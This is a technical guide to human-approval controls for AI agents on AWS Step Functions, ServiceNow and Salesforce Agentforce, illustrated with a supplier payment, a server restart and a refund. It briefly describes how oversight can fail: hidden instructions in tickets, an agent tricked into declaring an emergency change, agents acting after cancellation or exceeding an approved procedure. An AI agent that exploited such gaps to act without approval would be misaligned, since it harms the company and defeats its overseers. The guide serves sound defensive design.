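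The approval application holds the credentials for these calls, so it should check who has signed in and whether that person may approve this payment. The agent should have neither the token nor permission to return it, since with both it could release its own payment. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS has just previewed separate identities for individual agents, which may make it easier to give an agent fewer permissions than the application around it.

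The AWS tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, which includes complete code, shows how much of this is left to the customer. The workflow emails the approver two links, one to approve and one to reject. Each link contains the token, and opening it runs a small program that returns the token to Step Functions. The links require no login, so anyone who has the email can approve, including a colleague it was forwarded to. A mail filter that opens links to scan them might also trigger an approval. The result names the email address that the developer entered during setup, regardless of who opened the link. The email gives only the name of the workflow run, so the finance manager would not see the amount or the supplier.

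The tutorial demonstrates callback tokens reasonably well, but it would be a poor control on payments. Replacing the links with a page that requires the manager to sign in would fix its most serious flaw.

The tutorial also reports a rejection through SendTaskSuccess, but with different text, and a later state distinguishes it from an approval. This has the same risk as a rejected approval in Power Automate, because the workflow goes on to make the payment if the developer forgets that later state. Reporting a rejection through SendTaskFailure is safer because the run then ends unless the developer has added a state to handle the failure.

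### Separating the agent from the wait

The Step Functions state that runs an AgentCore agent can't also wait for the manager. According to AWS's *Invoke Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness with Step Functions*, the state doesn't support callback tokens. It sends the agent a request, receives the reply and finishes, all within 15 minutes.

The agent state also leaves tool calls out of its output. If the agent stops to call an inline payment function, the output shows that it stopped to use a tool and includes any text the agent wrote, but not the amount, the account or the ID needed to answer the call. An inline function is therefore a poor way to pass a pending action to Step Functions.

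The developer has to put the agent and the wait in separate states. For the $7,200 invoice, the agent state would read the document and reply with the invoice number. The next state would use ordinary code to look up the amount, the account and the date the account changed. A third state would send those details and the token to the approval application and wait. Once the manager approved, ordinary code would check the account again and pay, without involving the agent. If the company wanted the agent to explain the outcome to the clerk, a later agent state could continue the conversation using the same session ID.

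After 15 minutes, the workflow stops waiting, but the agent keeps running until it reaches its own time limit. Stopping the whole workflow doesn't stop the agent either, so an agent with a payment tool could pay an invoice after someone has canceled the run. AWS advises customers to set the agent's limit to 15 minutes or less, mainly to avoid unexpected costs. Giving the agent no payment tool is better protection against unwanted payments.

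### Keeping the agent alive while it waits

A company can also leave the agent running during the wait. AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts agents, supports asynchronous tasks. The agent accepts the clerk's request, replies at once that approval is pending, and continues in the background. AWS suggests this approach for cases such as collecting decisions from several reviewers.

The runtime regularly pings each agent to check its health. The agent's code registers the approval as a background task when the approval starts and marks the task complete when the approval ends. While the task is open, the agent responds to pings with "HealthyBusy". Otherwise it responds with "Healthy", which means it is idle.

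Two mistakes end the session after 15 minutes. The first is to wait for the manager in the same thread that answers pings, which blocks the health check, as mentioned earlier. The developer has to put the wait in a separate thread or use asynchronous code. The second is to forget to register the task. The agent then answers every ping with "Healthy", and the runtime shuts it down for being idle.

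AWS caps an ordinary agent session at eight hours and warns that its state is temporary, so an approval request sent on Friday afternoon would be lost by Saturday morning. AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), a summary of its August releases, describes a newer option with sessions of up to 14 days on dedicated servers. That would cover the weekend, but the company would have to keep a server running while the agent waited for approval.

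AWS notes that such a background task typically waits for a Step Functions callback or a similar outside signal. For a decision that may take days, it is simpler to let the agent finish after it proposes the payment and start it again when the manager answers.

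## ServiceNow approvals and the reuse of IT change control

ServiceNow already stores IT work as records, such as incidents (reports that something has broken) and change requests, and a record can wait for days without an agent running. The platform offers two ways to involve a person in an agent's work. Supervised execution, the newer one, makes the agent pause for a named user while it works. The approval system, which predates the agents, makes a flow wait until someone approves a record.

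### Supervised execution

A maker can turn on supervision for a single tool or for a whole agent. To supervise a tool, the maker sets its execution mode to "Supervised", and a person must then approve the tool's action before it executes, according to ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*. For example, an agent that manages servers could read logs without approval and pause only when it calls the restart tool.

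A maker supervises a whole agent through a flow, much like one in Power Automate. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a flow step that runs an agent either in autonomous mode, without human involvement, or in supervised mode, where it needs a person's input or approval to run. Supervised mode is the closest ServiceNow comes to stopping an agent at every step, but the number of pauses depends on the workflow, so a maker should test where they occur. The tool setting is better for stopping one specific action.

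The maker also names a support user, whom ServiceNow's assistant, Now Assist, contacts to review the agent's work. The "Wait for completion" option pauses the flow until the agent has finished. In ServiceNow's example, an agent drafts an explanation of how an incident was resolved, the flow waits for the support user to respond, and a later step emails the result. Without this option, the flow would continue while the support user was still reading and could announce a restart that nobody had approved.

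The step returns "Success" if the agent ran, even if the server did not restart. A careful maker would have the flow check the server directly.

People can also start an agent's workflow with a button on a record. According to a March 2026 post by samyukthare, a ServiceNow employee, the workflow pauses at defined checkpoints and its status changes to "Input needed". The supervisor might then have to type some text, pick a date, or approve one item or all of them. According to ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows*, only the user in the "Supervised by" field can answer, though others can see the questions. That restriction is useful, but in samyukthare's description the technician who presses the button also supervises the run, so the confirmation comes from the requester. For an independent approver, the maker has to name someone else as the support user in a flow, or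 use the approvals on records.

### Approvals on records

ServiceNow built its approvals for employee requests. ServiceNow's *Approval rules*, which describes an older version, gives the example of a manager rejecting a request for a company car. In the current version, described in *Ask for Approval action*, approval is a step in a flow. The flow's maker chooses a record and sets rules for who must approve it. ServiceNow then creates approval records for those people or groups in a table that also stores a written reason for the request. The flow waits for their answers, and a due date can keep it from waiting indefinitely.

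The rules can require approval from one person, everyone, a percentage of approvers or a fixed number. Another option requires everyone to respond but only one person to approve. With five approvers, a request could therefore pass with one approval and four rejections, unless the maker adds a separate rule for rejections.

The step outputs one of seven states, and a later condition has to test it, as in Power Automate. The condition should test for "Approved" rather than rule out "Rejected", because the other states include "Cancelled", "Skipped" and "No Longer Required". For example, a request can end as "Cancelled" if the maker wrote an approval rule without a rejection rule and the approvals never came. A flow that restarts the server unless the state is "Rejected" would also restart it after that cancellation.

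ServiceNow also creates approval records for inactive users by default, so that a flow keeps working after someone leaves. A request may therefore go to a manager who has left the company. An administrator can change this default with a system property.

An approval on a record stops only the flow that contains the approval. As with the supplier payment, the restart has to come after the approval in the flow, and the agent should have no other way to trigger it.

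### How IT departments control changes

The most developed use of these approvals is change control, which IT departments use to prevent their own staff from disrupting services. WaTech's *ITSM Change Process Guide* (2024), from Washington State's IT agency, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect an IT service. A server restart usually counts. The person who wants a change files a change request, and the type of change determines which approvals are needed. ServiceNow's *Change types* lists three types.

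A standard change is a routine, low-risk procedure that the company has approved in advance, such as renewing a website's security certificate. It has repeatable steps and a history of success. Staff open it from a template, and nobody has to approve the individual request.

A normal change, such as an upgrade of an important database server, needs two levels of approval. A peer or technical specialist reviews it first, and then the change advisory board (CAB), which often meets weekly, considers it.

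An emergency change skips the peer review and goes straight to the board's approval group, because a service is down or an attacker is exploiting a flaw and the fix can't wait.

Companies also score the risk of a change, usually from how likely it is to fail and how much would stop working if it did. At Auburn University, the risk level determines how far ahead staff must submit a normal change. Companies restrict when changes can be made, too. They set aside maintenance windows for changes, such as early Sunday morning, and allow none during blackout windows, such as payroll days. Motadata's *Change Management*, the documentation for a competing product, describes a shared calendar for spotting changes that would conflict.

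### One restart by three routes

In a hypothetical payroll system with two web servers and one database server, an agent monitors alerts and can propose a restart when a server runs low on memory.

If the alert concerns a web server, the restart can be a standard change. The other web server can handle the traffic for a few minutes, so little can go wrong. The board has already approved a template that moves users to the other server, restarts the first and checks that it works. The agent opens a change from the template with the server's name, and the flow carries out the remaining steps. Auburn University also treats server patching, which often requires a restart, as a standard change and approves it automatically.

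Restarting the database server is different because nobody can use payroll until it is back. This is a normal change. The agent files the request on Tuesday, a database specialist reviews it on Wednesday, the board authorizes it on Thursday, and the flow performs it in Sunday's maintenance window. The flow could look like this:

```
1  Alert: database memory at 96%
2  Use an AI agent                 diagnose only, no restart tool
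     Wait for completion: on
3  Create a change request         server, proposed time, reason,
                                   what to do if it fails
4  Apply Change Approval Policy    specialist, then the board
5  If the state is Approved:
     wait for the maintenance window
     check that the restart is still needed
     restart the server named in the change request
6  Record the result
```

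Step 4 takes the approvers from a policy that the company maintains separately. ServiceNow's *Use the Apply Change Approval Policy flow action* explains that this step calls "Ask for Approval" to create the requests. Step 5 includes a check because someone may have fixed the memory problem since Tuesday, and an unnecessary restart could still go wrong.

If the database freezes on payday morning, the fix becomes an emergency change. The request skips the specialist and goes to the board's approval group, whose members may answer within minutes. Practice varies, though. Under Stanford University IT's *High Level Process Flow by Change Type*, an emergency change starts from an incident of the highest priority and is recorded afterward. This works well when a person restarts a frozen database and then fills in the form, but if the same rule covers an agent, the agent can restart the database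 without an approval step.

It would also be unwise to let the agent choose the change type, since an attacker could trick it into declaring an emergency to get less review. The same applies to the risk score if the agent fills in the questionnaire used to calculate it. Ordinary code can set the type by looking up which services depend on a server, while a person declares any emergency.

### What happens when an agent files the request

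People have always filed change requests, so change control assumes that each request has a named requester, a justification that somebody thought about and a plan for undoing the change, and that reviewers can handle the volume. Some of these assumptions hold better than others when an agent files the request.

Approval rules often depend on the requester. In ServiceNow's *Getting started with flows*, a purchase over $1,000 goes to the manager of whoever opened the request. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default as the person who invoked it, but can also run as an "AI user", an account with its own fixed roles. In the default case, the rule can look up that person's manager. An AI user has a manager only if someone has entered one. An agent triggered by an alert runs in a system session that isn't tied to any person. A rule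 that sends the restart agent's request to the requester's manager may therefore find no one.

With an AI user, a requester's rank is also a weaker guide to what the request can do. ServiceNow checks whether a person may invoke the agent, but that check doesn't limit what the agent can do afterward. An intern might start an agent that restarts servers the intern has no permission to touch. Choosing approvers by what the action affects is safer. For example, whoever is responsible for payroll would approve a restart of the payroll database.

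*ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's permitted actions and its accountable owner. An approval rule can use it to find a person to ask, though an agent's owner may know nothing about payroll. In ServiceNow's demonstration, an agent could refund up to $25 by itself. It completed an $18 refund, but the system rejected a $40 refund because it was above the threshold for human review. The rejection prevents an unapproved refund, but the customer still needs the money, so the company has to build the step that sends the $40 request to a person.

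IT change control assumes that people can review the volume of changes, and this is probably the first assumption to fail when companies reuse it for AI agents. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that large organizations can have dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, too many for a weekly meeting even when people make them all. At Spotify, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes merged each month, and the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls as a result. LinearB's *AI in software development*, a vendor's analysis of 8.1 million proposed code changes, found that those from AI agents waited 17.6 hours for a reviewer to start, against 3.4 hours for unassisted work. Only 32.7% of the AI changes were merged within 30 days,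 against 84.4% of unassisted ones. The figures don't show why agents' changes wait longer, but a company shouldn't assume its reviewers can keep up with the changes its agents produce.

The written justification loses much of its value when an agent writes it. Explaining why a server needed a restart took a technician some effort, and the explanation gave the reviewer a hint of whether the technician understood the problem. A language model can write a fluent reason for any restart, including a pointless one, so the reviewer learns less from the "Approval Reason" field. AWS recommends including an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. ServiceNow already stores an agent's objective, tasks, messages and tool executions in an execution plan record, so a flow could link that record to the change request. The reviewer could then see whether the agent had checked the memory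 graph before concluding that memory was the problem.

A rollback plan describes how to undo a change that goes wrong. Motadata advises against making any change, especially a normal or emergency one, without a tested plan to revert it. An agent can write such a plan in seconds, but the plan still needs testing. Some actions, such as a server restart, can't be undone, so the plan has to cover what to do if the server doesn't come back. A payment or an email to a customer is even harder to remedy. However, an agent might be good at testing a plan on a copy of the system, a step people often skip for lack of time. A company could require the test result and have ordinary code check it before the request reaches a reviewer.

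Standard changes also assume that the procedure will be the same every time. A template for restarting a web server meets this assumption if the agent supplies only the server's name. If the agent gets a command line and works out the steps itself, it might restart the server properly 50 times and then, the next time, delete some files first to free memory. The board approved a specific procedure, so its approval doesn't cover other steps an agent takes as part of the same standard change.

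### Does approval by outsiders prevent failures?

If change control is to be the model for controlling agents, it matters whether it works. The best-known evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people in software and IT and sorted them into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how long restoring service took. The lowest group, 12% of respondents, released between once a month and once every six months. About half of their changes (46–60%) degraded a service and needed a fix, compared with 0–15% in the other groups.

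Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes in their organization needed approval from an outside body, such as a CAB or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that such approval achieves its purpose of lowering the rate of failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals could lead to more failures. Approvals slow down releases, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. Respondents with a clear change process that people understood were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

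This is decent evidence that boards are slow and weaker evidence that they don't prevent failures. DORA surveyed people once, so it can't easily tell whether boards cause poor performance or companies with frequent failures set up boards. DORA observes that organizations often react to failures by adding approvals. Company size could also explain part of the link. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes to heavy process and tightly connected systems. The survey reached people through mailing lists, social media and their contacts, so it probably overrepresents those who already favored fast releases. Since the lowest group had only about 120 people, the 2.6 figure is less precise than it looks.

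(One sentence in the report is confusing. It describes earlier research as finding heavyweight approvals "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. It is probably a slip. Kosli, a vendor, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by members of the same research team, as finding no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate.)

Other surveys have similar findings. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a CAB was not associated with availability or the failure rate. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that firms with rigid approval processes were far more likely to have inefficient change management. These are also correlations, but they make it less likely that DORA's result is peculiar to one sample.

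DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still cites the 2019 survey result. It recommends having a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. This review also satisfies segregation of duties. The board would coordinate teams and weigh business risks instead of approving individual changes.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people, found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. None of its headline findings is about approval boards. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) lists heavy bureaucracy, alongside manual testing, as a bottleneck for engineering teams. The bottleneck finding could suggest that AI makes boards even more harmful, but the 2025 result could support the opposite view, since unstable software is a reason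 to check more. The 2.6 figure comes from a time when people wrote nearly all the changes.

### The case from regulated firms

Banks and insurers have more reason to keep formal approval. Their regulators expect evidence that someone authorized each change, and a failed change can lock customers out of their accounts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Unlike DORA, it analyzed the changes themselves and used questionnaires and workshops only as a supplement.

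The results partly favor formal control. The FCA concluded that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. But governance covers much more than a board, and the same review found that frequent releases could reduce incidents and that heavy reliance on manual review contributed to failure.

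HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and at some firms the board had not rejected a single one. The FCA suggested that a board might act more like flight control, keeping changes from colliding, than like a check on their quality.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, though. Out-Law, a legal news service, puts the incident rate for major changes at 3.8%, so a board that stopped only the changes that were going to fail would still approve well over 90%. Staff may also prepare more carefully because they expect questions from a board. The boards that never rejected anything are harder to defend, since they approved every major change that failed at their firms.

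Emergency changes, which get less review, caused incidents slightly less often than changes overall (1.5% against 1.6%). The FCA suggested this may be because people take more care during an emergency. The result is weak evidence about agents, because an agent has no reason to be more careful in an emergency.

More recent work suggests that regulated firms can keep outside approval without a committee. *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* (Fleming), a study by the software company Octopus Deploy, looked at approval in financial services. Firms that used a committee from several departments scored roughly 40–60% lower on delivery than firms with a complicated chain of approvals but no committee. Involving the team's own manager helped, even compared with a single approval that left the manager out. Octopus sells deployment software, and its scores measure how quickly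 firms deliver changes, so the study can't show whether committees prevent failures. It does suggest that much of the delay comes from getting a group to meet, which isn't necessary when one approver can answer alone from a phone.

A post on ServiceNow's community blog argues that written approval policies can replace a change advisory board and still satisfy auditors if they address faulty changes, malicious insiders and outside attackers. Agents blur the line between insiders and outsiders, because an outsider who hides instructions in a support ticket may be able to use the agent's insider permissions. Change boards mostly look for honest mistakes, so a company that gives agents access to its servers also needs a check against manipulation.

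### Reusing older approval processes

Power Automate's approvals have a similar history, as do Salesforce's approval processes, which companies have long used for things like salespeople's discounts. Both developed around employees making requests to managers who knew them. Reusing them for agents makes sense because staff know how they work and the records already exist, but a process that worked for people may not work unchanged for agents.

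The most useful idea to borrow from change control is the standard change, a procedure that people review and approve once and software then follows many times without further approval. In accounts payable, the company could pre-approve payments up to a set amount when the invoice matches a purchase order and the supplier's bank account hasn't changed for 90 days. The $7,200 invoice would fail the last condition, so it would go to treasury and the finance manager. They would have time to review it properly because routine invoices would not reach them.

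Requests also need to be limited to the number a manager can check, since Power Automate's own limit is far higher. A maker could cap how many requests each person receives in a day and hold the rest. If people often reach the cap, the company needs either more approvers or more pre-approved procedures.

DORA's findings apply less well to payments. A software team can test a change before releasing it and can often reverse it within minutes, so review by a colleague and some automated tests may work as well as a change board. A payment can't be tested first, and if it goes to a fraudster, the bank may not get the money back. Fraudsters also design their invoices to pass automated checks. An approver from outside the team who phones the supplier is therefore probably worth the delay, even if a change board for software isn't.

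Companies should be most cautious about copying the emergency route. IT departments have it because an outage costs money every minute. But fraudsters often make their invoices seem urgent by threatening to stop deliveries unless the company pays today. An agent that reads such an invoice should have no way to mark the payment as an emergency. If the threat is real, the clerk can phone the finance manager and ask for a quick answer.

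## Agentforce escalation: transferring a conversation versus approving an action

In Salesforce's Agentforce, escalation means an AI agent leaves a conversation and a human representative takes over. This handoff isn't an approval step, because no action is waiting for a yes or no. Salesforce also has approvals, but companies have to connect them to their agents themselves.

A furniture shop might use an agent to answer customers in a web chat. A customer whose $640 table arrived with a cracked leg asks for a refund 40 days after delivery, but the shop's policy allows refunds for only 30 days.

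### How a conversation reaches a representative

An Agentforce agent divides its work into topics, each with its own instructions and actions, and a model picks the topic that fits the customer's message. One of the standard topics is Escalation. A guide by Salesforce (2025) sets it up for an invented maker of medical devices. At the furniture shop, the same setup would work like this:

1. The customer asks for a person, or the model judges the request too complex or sensitive, and the agent switches to the Escalation topic.
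2. The agent tells the customer that it is checking whether anyone is available.
3. An outbound Omni-Channel flow starts. Omni-Channel is Salesforce's system for distributing work among staff, and the flow counts the representatives who are online for the chat queue.
4. If at least one is online, the flow sends the chat session and its history to the queue.
5. The queue offers the chat to the least busy representative. Each chat takes up 25% of a person's capacity, so nobody gets more than four at once.
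6. The representative accepts the chat, reads the history and replies to the customer in the same window.

The availability check is crude. If the only representative online already has four chats and 20 customers are waiting, the flow still transfers the customer. The check also returns the number of waiting chats, so a maker can easily add a limit.

The representative receives the conversation and, according to Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Smart*, can use the same support console as the agent. A company can add a note on why the agent escalated. Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents* describes a setup in which the agent summarizes the reason and a flow saves the summary in a custom field on the session record. The model writes this note, so it can be wrong in the same way as the rest of the chat.

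The representative reads that the customer wants $640 back and has to work out what to do, because there is no prepared refund to approve.

### Skipping the instructions, or setting conditions

By default, escalation skips the Escalation topic's instructions, according to Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff*, an article about agents that answer the phone. A hidden action starts the escalation flow as soon as the model picks the topic. The customer reaches a person quickly, but the agent can't first ask for an order number or open a case (Salesforce's record of a customer's problem).

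To set conditions on escalation, a maker sets the topic's `canEscalate` field to true and writes the conditions into the topic's instructions. In Salesforce's examples, the agent may escalate only after the customer has given an email address, or only after the agent has created a case. The instructions have to include "Escalation" in quotation marks because that is the name of the hidden action. The furniture shop could require an order number and a description of the damage.

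The model may not always follow these conditions. Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, allows stricter ones. An example in the *Agent Script Reference* makes the escalation tool available only during business hours, so the model doesn't have it at night. Another, in *Agent Script Blocks*, also requires the customer to have passed an identity check. That keeps strangers from reaching representatives, but someone locked out of a hijacked account might fail the check and never reach a person.

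It is less clear how the default behavior fits with Salesforce's guide, which puts instructions in the Escalation topic without mentioning `canEscalate`. One instruction tells the agent to ask for a missing email address, but the default would presumably skip that step. The difference may be because the guide covers web chat and the article covers phone calls. A maker should test whether the agent asks for the address.

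Customers' replies to a transfer offer are also worth testing. Orbe, a user on Salesforce's forum, built an agent that finished a task and then offered to transfer the customer. Customers who answered "yes" stayed with the agent, but those who said "escalate" were transferred.

### When no representative is available

If no representative is online, the agent continues the conversation and keeps its context. It attempts escalation only once per session, so a customer who asks for a person at 8:55, when the first representative starts at 9:00, may have to open a new chat to reach one.

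If a transfer fails, the agent can create a case instead. In Salesforce's guide, the maker adds a case-creation action to the Escalation topic and instructs the agent to acknowledge the failed transfer, offer to log a case and share the case number. A representative can then answer the next day.

The agent keeps its other tools after a failed escalation. If one of them issues refunds, the agent can still refund the $640 a minute later because the customer insisted. An approval step would have held the refund even if no manager was available.

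### What a handoff leaves to the representative

If the agent had instead proposed the $640 refund for that order and a workflow had sent it to a manager, the manager would have approved or rejected it without speaking to the customer. After an approval, the workflow would have issued the refund.

After a handoff, the representative can refund the money, send a new leg, offer $100 off or refuse. They have to carry out whatever they choose, and if they forget, the customer gets nothing.

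| | Handoff | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | How to handle the customer's problem | Whether one specific action goes ahead |
| Who executes the action | The representative | The agent or workflow |
| What resumes | The conversation, without the agent | The paused run |
| What the system records | The chat, the transfer and perhaps a reason | The request, the approver and the decision |

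A handoff is the better choice when the agent may have misunderstood the problem. A manager who sees only "refund $640" doesn't know that the customer would have been happy with a new leg, but a representative can ask the customer.

A handoff is weaker as a financial control because the same representative decides on the refund and issues it, so there is no segregation of duties. If the shop wants a second person to authorize large refunds, it needs an approval step for its representatives as well as its agent. The transfer record doesn't help much either, because it only shows who took over the chat, and someone has to match it to the separate refund transaction.

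### Confirmation before an action

The easiest pause to add in Agentforce is a confirmation. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists the `require_user_confirmation` setting, which makes the customer confirm before the agent runs an action. Its *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires add-ons that other companies build for Agentforce to get confirmation for any action that changes data or does something sensitive, such as sending email on the user's behalf.

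Asking the customer to confirm a refund can prevent a refund for the wrong order, but it can't enforce the 30-day policy, because the customer wants the money.

Salesforce sometimes calls a confirmation an approval. Its *Jen's top spring '26 features* describes an agent that helps administrators configure Salesforce and "only makes changes with your approval". Here, the administrator is approving a change they asked for themselves.

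### Putting a refund behind a real approval

The shop can use Salesforce's own approval features to bring in an independent approver. A flow can start one of the older approval processes, or the shop can use flow approvals, introduced in Spring 2025, to build the whole approval inside a flow. Flow approvals come at no extra cost, according to Doroftei's *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes*, and divide the work into stages. An approval step in a stage waits for a person, and a background step runs without one. The approver can be a user, a queue or a group, and can respond on the record's page or by replying to an email with a keyword. Salesforce's *Flow Orchestration Is Now a Standard Flow Type* (2026) describes pauses of days or weeks in such flows.

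A flow approval can start automatically when someone creates or changes a record, or another process can start it. *Step-by-Step Guide to Flow Approval Process in Salesforce* lists code, a button and a web request as options for the second method. An Agentforce action can run a flow or code, so an agent can use either method.

Starting from a record is probably safer, because the agent can't create the refund request without also starting the approval. One possible design is:

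```
1  Agent action: request a refund     order number
2  Flow looks up the order            table, 640, delivered 40 days ago
     and creates a refund request
3  The new record starts the approval
4  Stage 1, approval step             refunds manager; record locked
5  If the decision is "Approve":
     Stage 2, background step         refund the amount on the record
6  Notify the customer by email       approved or rejected
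```

The agent tells the customer that the request has gone to a manager, and the chat can end there. The agent supplies only the order number, for the same reason as in the supplier-payment flow. The lookup should check that the order belongs to this customer. Salesforce's security rules suggest doing this with the customer ID from the identity check, which the customer can't enter or change.

As in Power Automate, the run continues after a rejection, so the refund needs the condition in step 5. Doroftei's example omits this condition because its next step only writes the manager's decision to a field on the record.

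Locking the record keeps others from changing the $640 while the manager considers it. The maker can also let the approver edit the record, but this has the same weakness as an editable payment form.

A customer-facing agent runs under its own Salesforce account with its own permissions. The shop should give that account permission to create refund requests but not to edit them or issue refunds.

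Salesforce has demonstrated a similar Agentforce setup in which a flow updates a record only after someone approves the change.

The shop could also reverse the arrangement and put the agent inside a flow, which Salesforce has allowed since Summer 2025. According to UnofficialSF's *Salesforce Agentic Orchestration and Flow*, the person building the flow can specify which values the agent should return for later steps to use. A customer would fill in a complaint form, and the agent would read it and return a suggested remedy and amount. The flow would then send the suggestion to a manager, so the agent would not need access to refunds.

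In one Agent Script example, the script moves the conversation to a subagent (the Agent Script counterpart of a topic) called `approval_workflow` if a variable called `approval_required` is true. Despite the subagent's name, this move only gives the model different instructions and tools. A person decides only if the maker has built a request to a person into that subagent. The model may also set the variable, in which case it determines whether a refund needs approval.

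### A 2026 feature that holds emails

Salesforce has added ready-made approval controls to Agentforce Engagement, a sales agent that writes to potential customers and used to be called Agentforce Lead Nurturing (Marshall, 2026, *Sales Cloud*). A sales team can review every email before the agent sends it, review only the first email to each person, or use a flow to determine which emails need approval.

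This is a full approval, since a person releases a message the agent has written. Reviewing only the first email is the weakest option, because that email is usually a polite introduction, while a later one might offer a discount in reply to a question. A flow can avoid missing such later emails by checking the record, for instance by holding every email to a customer who is negotiating a contract. The controls apply only to this agent's emails, so they wouldn't help the furniture shop with its refund.

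### Cases between the two

Some arrangements are hard to classify. The most useful test is whether software is holding a specific action that a person's answer will release.

A representative who takes over a chat may still be asked to approve an action that the AI prepared. Salesforce's *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release* (2026) describes an assistant that follows a representative's conversations and keeps an up-to-date plan for resolving each case. If such a plan included a "Refund $640" button, a representative who clicked it would be approving a pending action with the amount already filled in, even though the conversation had been transferred. If the plan only suggested considering a refund, and the representative opened the refund form and entered an amount, they would be issuing the refund themselves.

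In both cases the record may show only that the representative issued a refund. To find out later whether its staff accept whatever the AI suggests, the shop also has to store the AI's suggestion.

Sometimes the supervisor only gets an alert. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes an action called Raise Flag for Supervisor. The maker lists what should raise a flag, such as a refund request or an angry customer, and the flag appears in the supervisor's list of live chats. The alert is neither an approval nor a handoff, because the agent keeps going and may have refunded the $640 by the time the supervisor opens the transcript. If the supervisor clicks "Transfer to Rep", the alert becomes a handoff, which removes the agent and starts the usual outbound flow but doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done.

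Unlike escalation, live monitoring lets supervisors see every active chat, flagged or not, and transfer one that the agent would never have escalated. However, somebody has to be watching, and a busy shop may have hundreds of chats at once.

"Escalation" can also mean something close to an approval. In the *Escalations* documentation from UiPath, an automation software company, an agent fills in a form and sends it to a person, who picks an outcome. The agent's builder chooses whether the agent continues or ends after each outcome. If a manager approves a refund and the agent then issues it, the manager has approved an action without taking over from the agent.

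This approval is loose, though. A prompt tells the model when to escalate. UiPath suggests an instruction such as "Before using Tool X, be sure to raise the Human Confirmation escalation", so the tool remains usable if the model skips the escalation. The agent continues after the manager answers, and nothing in that setup holds the agent to the amount the manager saw. If a maker selects "Continue" for a rejection, the agent can also try something else, including the refund.

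UiPath can also store a person's answer and apply it to comparable cases without asking again. A manager who allows a late refund for one loyal customer with a cracked table might not realize that the next late refund could go through because of that decision.

### The agent that never asks for help

Handoff depends on someone in the conversation noticing a problem. In Salesforce's example, a customer asks about the tax consequences of withdrawing retirement savings. The agent identifies this as a question for a financial advisor and transfers the customer. It can also respond to signs of frustration, such as repeated exclamation points.

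A mistaken refund may not trigger a handoff. If the agent misreads the policy and refunds the $640, it detects no problem that would make it escalate. The customer is happy with the refund and has little reason to ask for a person, and a fraudster who invented the cracked leg has even less. Handoff is a reasonable safeguard against failures that annoy customers, but it gives little protection against mistakes that please them or that they can't see, such as a change to the wrong record.

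Companies also have an incentive to reduce handoffs. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* says the ideal goal is to increase an agent's deflection rate, the share of questions it answers without a human representative. The fictional company in Salesforce's guide wants to improve its deflection rate by 40%, and Salesforce promotes its Winter '27 release as bringing "fewer handoffs". Fewer handoffs make sense for questions about delivery times, but a team credited with reducing escalations may also eliminate ones that would have caught a bad refund, and its figures will still improve. A low escalation rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is competent or overconfident.

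An approval step attached to the refund avoids this weakness because it applies whether or not anyone is worried. The shop could let the agent refund up to $50 within the 30 days, send all other refunds to a manager, and keep escalation for customers who want to talk to a person. To test this, someone can ask for a late $640 refund while staying friendly and never mentioning a human. If the refund goes out without a manager's approval, the shop is still relying on the agent to escalate.

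## Who may approve

In the examples so far, a finance manager approved the supplier payment and a refunds manager approved the refund. A company could have chosen other people, who know different things and answer for different things. For the $7,200 invoice with the new bank account, the main candidates are these:

| Candidate | What they know | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk who asked for the payment | Which invoice they meant to pay | Making a correct request |
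| The clerk's manager | Whether this supplier is part of the clerk's job | The clerk's work |
| The budget owner | Whether the department ordered the goods | The money spent |
| Treasury, the specialist group | How to verify a bank account | The verification |
| The maker | How the flow works | The flow's design |

The clerk's manager could approve in good faith and still send the money to a fraudster, because managers don't learn who owns an account as part of their job. Treasury can find that out but may not know whether the goods arrived. ServiceNow gives a similar example. An employee's manager, who knows whether the employee needs the data, approves a request for access to Social Security numbers, but a security group that knows the risks can still reject it.

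The maker is usually the second-weakest choice of approver, after the clerk. A maker rarely knows anything about a particular invoice and may be reluctant to keep stopping an agent they built. In the payroll restart, whoever is responsible for payroll has the budget owner's role.

### How each platform picks an approver

In Power Automate, the flow's maker fills in an "Assigned to" field with email addresses or user IDs. Microsoft's *Get started with approvals* explains that these can belong to any user in the company's Microsoft directory, including guests. If an approver has no role in the environment where the flow runs, Microsoft normally assigns one automatically. That role lets them answer requests whether or not the company allows them to spend $7,200.

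When a request goes to several people, the maker also picks an approval type:

- **First to respond:** one answer, either way, settles the request.
- **Everyone must approve:** the flow waits for all the approvers, but a single rejection ends the wait.
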